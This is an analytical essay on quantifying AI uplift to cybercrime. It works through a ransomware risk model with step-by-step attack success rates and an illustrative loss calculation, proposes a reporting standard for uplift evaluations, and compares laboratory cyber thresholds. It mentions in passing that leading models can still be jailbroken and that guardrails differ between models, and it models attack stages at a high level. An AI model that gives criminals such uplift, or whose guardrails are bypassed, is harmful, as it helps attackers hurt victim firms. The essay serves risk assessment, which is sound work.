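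Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts to answer these questions, and nine accepted. The experts gave a best guess, a plausible range and their reasons, discussed their answers in a workshop and then estimated again. This took so long that they covered only one scenario, ransomware against small firms. For all nine scenarios, the researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate experts in five roles, such as a malware analyst and a network defender. A human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

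To combine the estimates, a computer picked a random value for each factor from one expert's range, multiplied the values and repeated this many times. The average loss rose with 2025 AI in seven of the nine scenarios. It fell for espionage and for ransomware against large firms, partly because the simulated experts thought that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. Their ranges were also narrower than those in the baseline. Narrower ranges can lower the average by removing a small chance of very high losses, even if the most likely loss stays the same, so the method itself may have produced some of the fall.

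In the one scenario that both human and simulated experts estimated, the humans expected far more extra harm, in some cases over ten times as much. The two groups mostly agreed about probabilities, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. The results for the other eight scenarios might therefore have been much higher if people had made the estimates.

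### Ransomware against small firms

In the scenario with human estimates, the offenders are ransomware affiliates working in groups of about ten. They attack companies with 75 to 250 employees, break in through unpatched software, copy the files and then encrypt them.

| Factor, without AI | Best guess | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 1 to 40 |
| Attempts per group each year | 200 | 75 to 500 |
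| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% | Given step by step |
| Ransom, averaged over all victims | $165,000 | $50,000 to $400,000 |
| Victim's recovery cost | $650,000 | $300,000 to $1.5 million |

The number of groups comes from a chain of assumptions. Murray and colleagues start with about 700 affiliates and assume that 200 of them are groups of this size. They then assume that 80 of the 200 attack firms of the right size, that 32 of the 80 both steal and encrypt data, and that about ten of the 32 get in through software flaws. They chose 40 per cent as the share that both steal and encrypt after finding figures for related measures that ranged from 30 to 96 per cent. Using 30 per cent would give seven groups, and using 96 per cent would give 22.

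They had three estimates of how many attacks a group attempts each year: 150 based on the working time available, 350 based on known successes, and 400 based on the income needed to keep the group together. They settled on 200 because they gave most weight to working time.

The success rate is the product of nine steps:

| Step | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Break in | 60% |
| Run malicious code | 50% |
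| Gain administrator rights | 70% |
| Explore the network | 85% |
| Reach other computers | 65% |
| Collect files | 90% |
| Keep control from outside | 90% |
| Copy the files out | 85% |
| Encrypt the victim's systems | 80% |

Each figure applies only if the earlier steps worked, and multiplying them gives 6.4 per cent. The expected yearly loss is then 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million. Four-fifths of this is the victims' recovery cost, which does not go to the criminals.

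With the AI of 2025, the simulated experts' estimates gave a 90 per cent range from $9 million to $1.7 billion, a factor of about 200. The most common result was $103 million. This shouldn't be compared with the $102 million baseline, because it is the peak of a very lopsided distribution, whereas the baseline comes from multiplying best guesses. Their closeness therefore doesn't show that AI made no difference. Murray and colleagues compare averages instead.

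### How a benchmark score becomes a probability

The weakest step in the estimate is the one from benchmark results to crime. The best AI result on BountyBench that Murray and colleagues knew of was five solved tasks, which ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 in their ordering of 47 tasks from easiest to hardest. They added these ranks to get 113, then found the longest run of tasks, starting from the easiest, whose ranks added up to less than that. The run ended at task 14, with a total of 105, so they treated the AI as able to do tasks 1 to 14, even though it had failed 12 of them and solved three harder ones.

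The experts then had to judge how an AI that could do task 14 would affect a gang trying to break into a company. Nobody has data connecting the two, so their answers are informed guesses. Some of the connections are especially weak. For example, Murray and colleagues used Cybench puzzles to estimate whether victims would pay and how much, although the puzzles involve no negotiation. This was one of the steps on which the human experts disagreed most. One expert gave the same answer for one factor at every level of AI ability, and another's figure for attackers with AI was a third of their figure for attackers without it.

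The benchmarks have also become too easy. Anthropic found that no public test of writing attack code was hard enough to measure Mythos Preview when it came out. The risk models have a setting for an AI that can solve every benchmark task. The simulated experts' most common result for that setting was $196 million. It is probably the closest setting to the AI of 2026, but the estimate would stay the same if AI improved further. Longer tasks may not solve this soon. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that measurements by METR, which tests how long a task AI can complete, are not robust enough at this level for precise comparisons.

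The calculation also treats its factors as independent. A commenter on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, the team's summary of the work, objected that attacks would multiply if they became more profitable, and that defenders would spend more as losses grew. The commenter thought asking experts directly for the total loss would be better. The team replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that a detailed model shows where they disagree. It accepted that assuming independence was a limitation and hoped to use both approaches in future. Asking for the total as well would take little extra effort, and a large gap between the two answers would suggest that the detailed model had left out something the experts considered important.

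### Which baseline the experts had in mind

The baseline already includes purchased tools, which in the ransomware scenario are rented ransomware, exploit code at $10,000 to $50,000 and crypters at $50 to $250 a month. So for groups already in business, the experts were comparing AI with something close to the market baseline.

The estimate of new groups is harder to interpret. To estimate how many people AI would bring into ransomware, an expert needs to know why those people hadn't already rented it. Some experts raised this problem, saying that the hardest part of becoming an affiliate wasn't technical and that LockBit had asked applicants for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others expected newcomers to use old leaked ransomware without joining a gang, but people could do that before AI.

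The scenario also requires the groups to exploit software flaws themselves. A real group might otherwise buy access from a broker, so using AI to break in could save it the broker's fee without leading to an additional attack. Murray and colleagues also assume that every attacker has unrestricted use of the AI. They suggest multiplying by the chance of getting such access, but left this out because even the leading models could still be jailbroken.

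### An illustrative estimate

The calculation below uses Murray and colleagues' ransomware figures as the market baseline. All the other numbers are invented to illustrate the method, so the result is not a forecast.

In the web-search baseline, the same groups can't rent ransomware or buy anything else. Only four of the ten manage to attack, and they do so less often and less successfully. AI helps these groups considerably. In the last row, the groups have both AI and the market. AI makes 30 per cent of the work in each attack ten times quicker. By the cost-share formula given earlier, this lets a group make 274 attempts a year instead of 200. One new group also starts attacking.

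| What the offenders can use | Groups | Attempts each | Success rate | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 4 | 100 | 3.2% | $10 million |
| Web search and AI | 8 | 150 | 5% | $48 million |
| Market | 10 | 200 | 6.4% | $102 million |
| Market and AI | 11 | 274 | 6.4% | $154 million |

AI adds $38 million to the loss compared with web search, multiplying it by 4.7, and $52 million compared with the market, multiplying it by 1.5. The second ratio is smaller despite the larger dollar increase because groups using the market were already causing large losses without AI.

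The worst mistake would be to multiply the $102 million of existing losses by the 4.7 from a web-search trial. The result would be $480 million of losses, so the estimate of extra harm would be $378 million, about seven times too high. The opposite mistake is to compare AI alone with the market. AI alone leads to $48 million of losses, less than half as much as the market, so this comparison would suggest that AI adds nothing. It would leave out the extra $52 million of losses that comes from using both.

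The next table starts from the $52 million and changes one input at a time. The ranges for existing groups and for loss per attack come from Murray and colleagues.

| Input | Range tried | Extra yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| Groups already active (new groups in proportion) | 1 to 40 | $5 million to $208 million |
| Share of the work that AI touches | 10% to 60% | $21 million to $142 million |
| Success rate with AI | 5% to 10% | $18 million to $139 million |
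| Loss per successful attack | $0.35 million to $1.9 million | $23 million to $123 million |
| New groups | 0 to 5 | $38 million to $108 million |
| How much quicker AI makes its share of the work | 2 to 100 times | $30 million to $58 million |

The input with the widest range is the number of such groups that already exist, which has nothing to do with AI. Nobody knows this number, and the extra loss in dollars is proportional to it. An assessor who can't find it out should report the percentage increase in losses instead, because the number of existing groups and the loss per attack then cancel out. In this example, AI increases losses by 51 per cent whether there are 10 groups or 40.

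The percentage of extra crime depends mainly on how much of the work AI is used for and how it changes the success rate. If AI is used for 10 per cent of the work, each group makes 220 attempts a year, and at 60 per cent, each makes 435. The speedup on that work matters less, as it does for cost savings. If hurried, noisy attacks succeeded only 4.2 per cent of the time, AI would add no successful attacks despite raising the number of attempts by half.

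Three further adjustments would each lower the estimate. If the groups spent half the time they saved on more attacks and took the rest off, the extra loss would be $31 million. If only half the groups, old and new, could get an AI model without working guardrails, it would be about $26 million. AI leads to about 65 more successful attacks in this example, and if another gang would have hit 20 of the firms hit in those attacks in the same year anyway, the extra loss would be $36 million.

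### What an uplift evaluation should report

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop paper, identifies the main obstacle to progress as fragmentation between benchmarks, safety arguments and partial estimates. An evaluation would be easier to use in a calculation like the one above if it reported the following:

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Offender | Skill, budget and contacts of the offender that the test represents |
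| Baseline | Everything the comparison group could use, buy or hire, with prices and dates |
| Step | Which steps the test covered, and their share of the crime's cost and failures |
| Cost per success | All spending, including on failed attempts, divided by the number of successes |
| Time | Hours of human work and total time, counting people who never finished |
| Reliability | Success rate over repeated attempts, with its uncertainty, and whether anyone was defending |
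| Human help | Who stepped in, how often, and what they needed to know |
| Access | Exact model version, and whether its guardrails were on |
| Open-weight alternative | The same test with the best model that anyone can download |
| Field indicators | What should change outside the laboratory if the result is right, and by when |

The baseline and the step are the most important items, because readers need them to tell which row of the illustrative estimate a result belongs in. Cost per success is the effective price described earlier, measured instead of assumed. The amount of human help an agent needs affects the number of new offenders. An agent that succeeds only when an expert intervenes twice an hour may save the expert time, but it won't bring in beginners.

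Field indicators make it possible to prove an estimate wrong. The ransomware example makes three predictions:

- **Service prices:** sellers whose work AI can do should charge less or deliver faster. Launderers might charge more, since more gangs would need them.
- **New entrants:** about one additional group should appear for every ten already active, and its members shouldn't have left another gang.
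- **Attack volume:** successful attacks on firms of this size through software flaws should rise by about half, from 128 to 193 a year.

If prices fell but the number of attacks stayed the same, AI would probably be saving criminals money without causing more crime. If attacks rose while prices and the number of groups stayed the same, the assessor should look for another cause, such as a serious flaw in a popular product.

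For this to work, researchers need to know about enough of the attacks. If they learned of every successful one, a rise from 128 to 193 would be far too large to be chance. If they learned of only a quarter, they would see a rise from about 32 to 48, and chance would produce a gap that big about 7 per cent of the time. National totals would not help. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate of $500 billion a year for the worldwide cost of cybercrime, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. An extra $52 million is about 0.01 per cent of the $500 billion estimate.

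### What the laboratories measure

AI companies' safety frameworks set thresholds at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Anterola and colleagues compared the cyber thresholds of three companies in July 2026:

| Company and framework | Threshold, in brief | Names a baseline? |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Enough uplift in high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Yes, no generative AI |
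| OpenAI, April 2025, "High" | Removes bottlenecks by automating whole attacks on reasonably protected targets, or by finding and exploiting useful flaws | No |
| OpenAI, April 2025, "Critical" | Builds attacks on unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | No |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | No cyber threshold | Not applicable |

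Google DeepMind's threshold is the closest to a measure of uplift. Its wording is compatible with the market baseline, since an offender without generative AI can still rent a kit, but it leaves out purchased tools and gives no dollar amount for what counts as severe. OpenAI's "High" threshold refers to bottlenecks, which are close to limiting steps, but a model could cross it by automating something criminals can already buy cheaply. Anthropic's earlier framework described the danger without setting a threshold, and the 2026 version dropped the category, although the company still tests for cyber skills.

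Anterola and colleagues propose expressing all these thresholds as expected yearly harm, multiplied by a factor for how the company releases the model, which could be highest for open weights. They describe their own numbers as illustrative. The result would depend heavily on the starting figure. A 1 per cent increase is $5 billion if the starting figure is the $500 billion estimate, but $166 million if it is the $16.6 billion of losses reported to the FBI for 2024.

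A threshold meant for catastrophes can also exclude ordinary crime. California's AI safety law, SB 53, covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Sixty-five more ransomware attacks at $800,000 each wouldn't meet the threshold, because it applies to each incident separately.

Companies' reports on their models mostly cover the "step" and "reliability" items in the specification. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic first had the model search for unknown flaws and write code to exploit them. It later added two harder academic benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, and an updated version of its own benchmark. These tests show how well a model writes attack code. They don't compare the model's code with a broker's price for the same code, or show whether a criminal who had it could get paid.

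Even an accurate capability score doesn't measure the effect of a company's safeguards. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's own document, points out that Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, but Fable 5 blocks more requests. They are therefore equally capable but could give a criminal very different amounts of help. The commentary also gives the opinion that GLM 5.3, an open model, is as capable as Mythos 5. Running all three models on the same tasks would test this and help estimate how much crime Fable 5's extra blocking could prevent.
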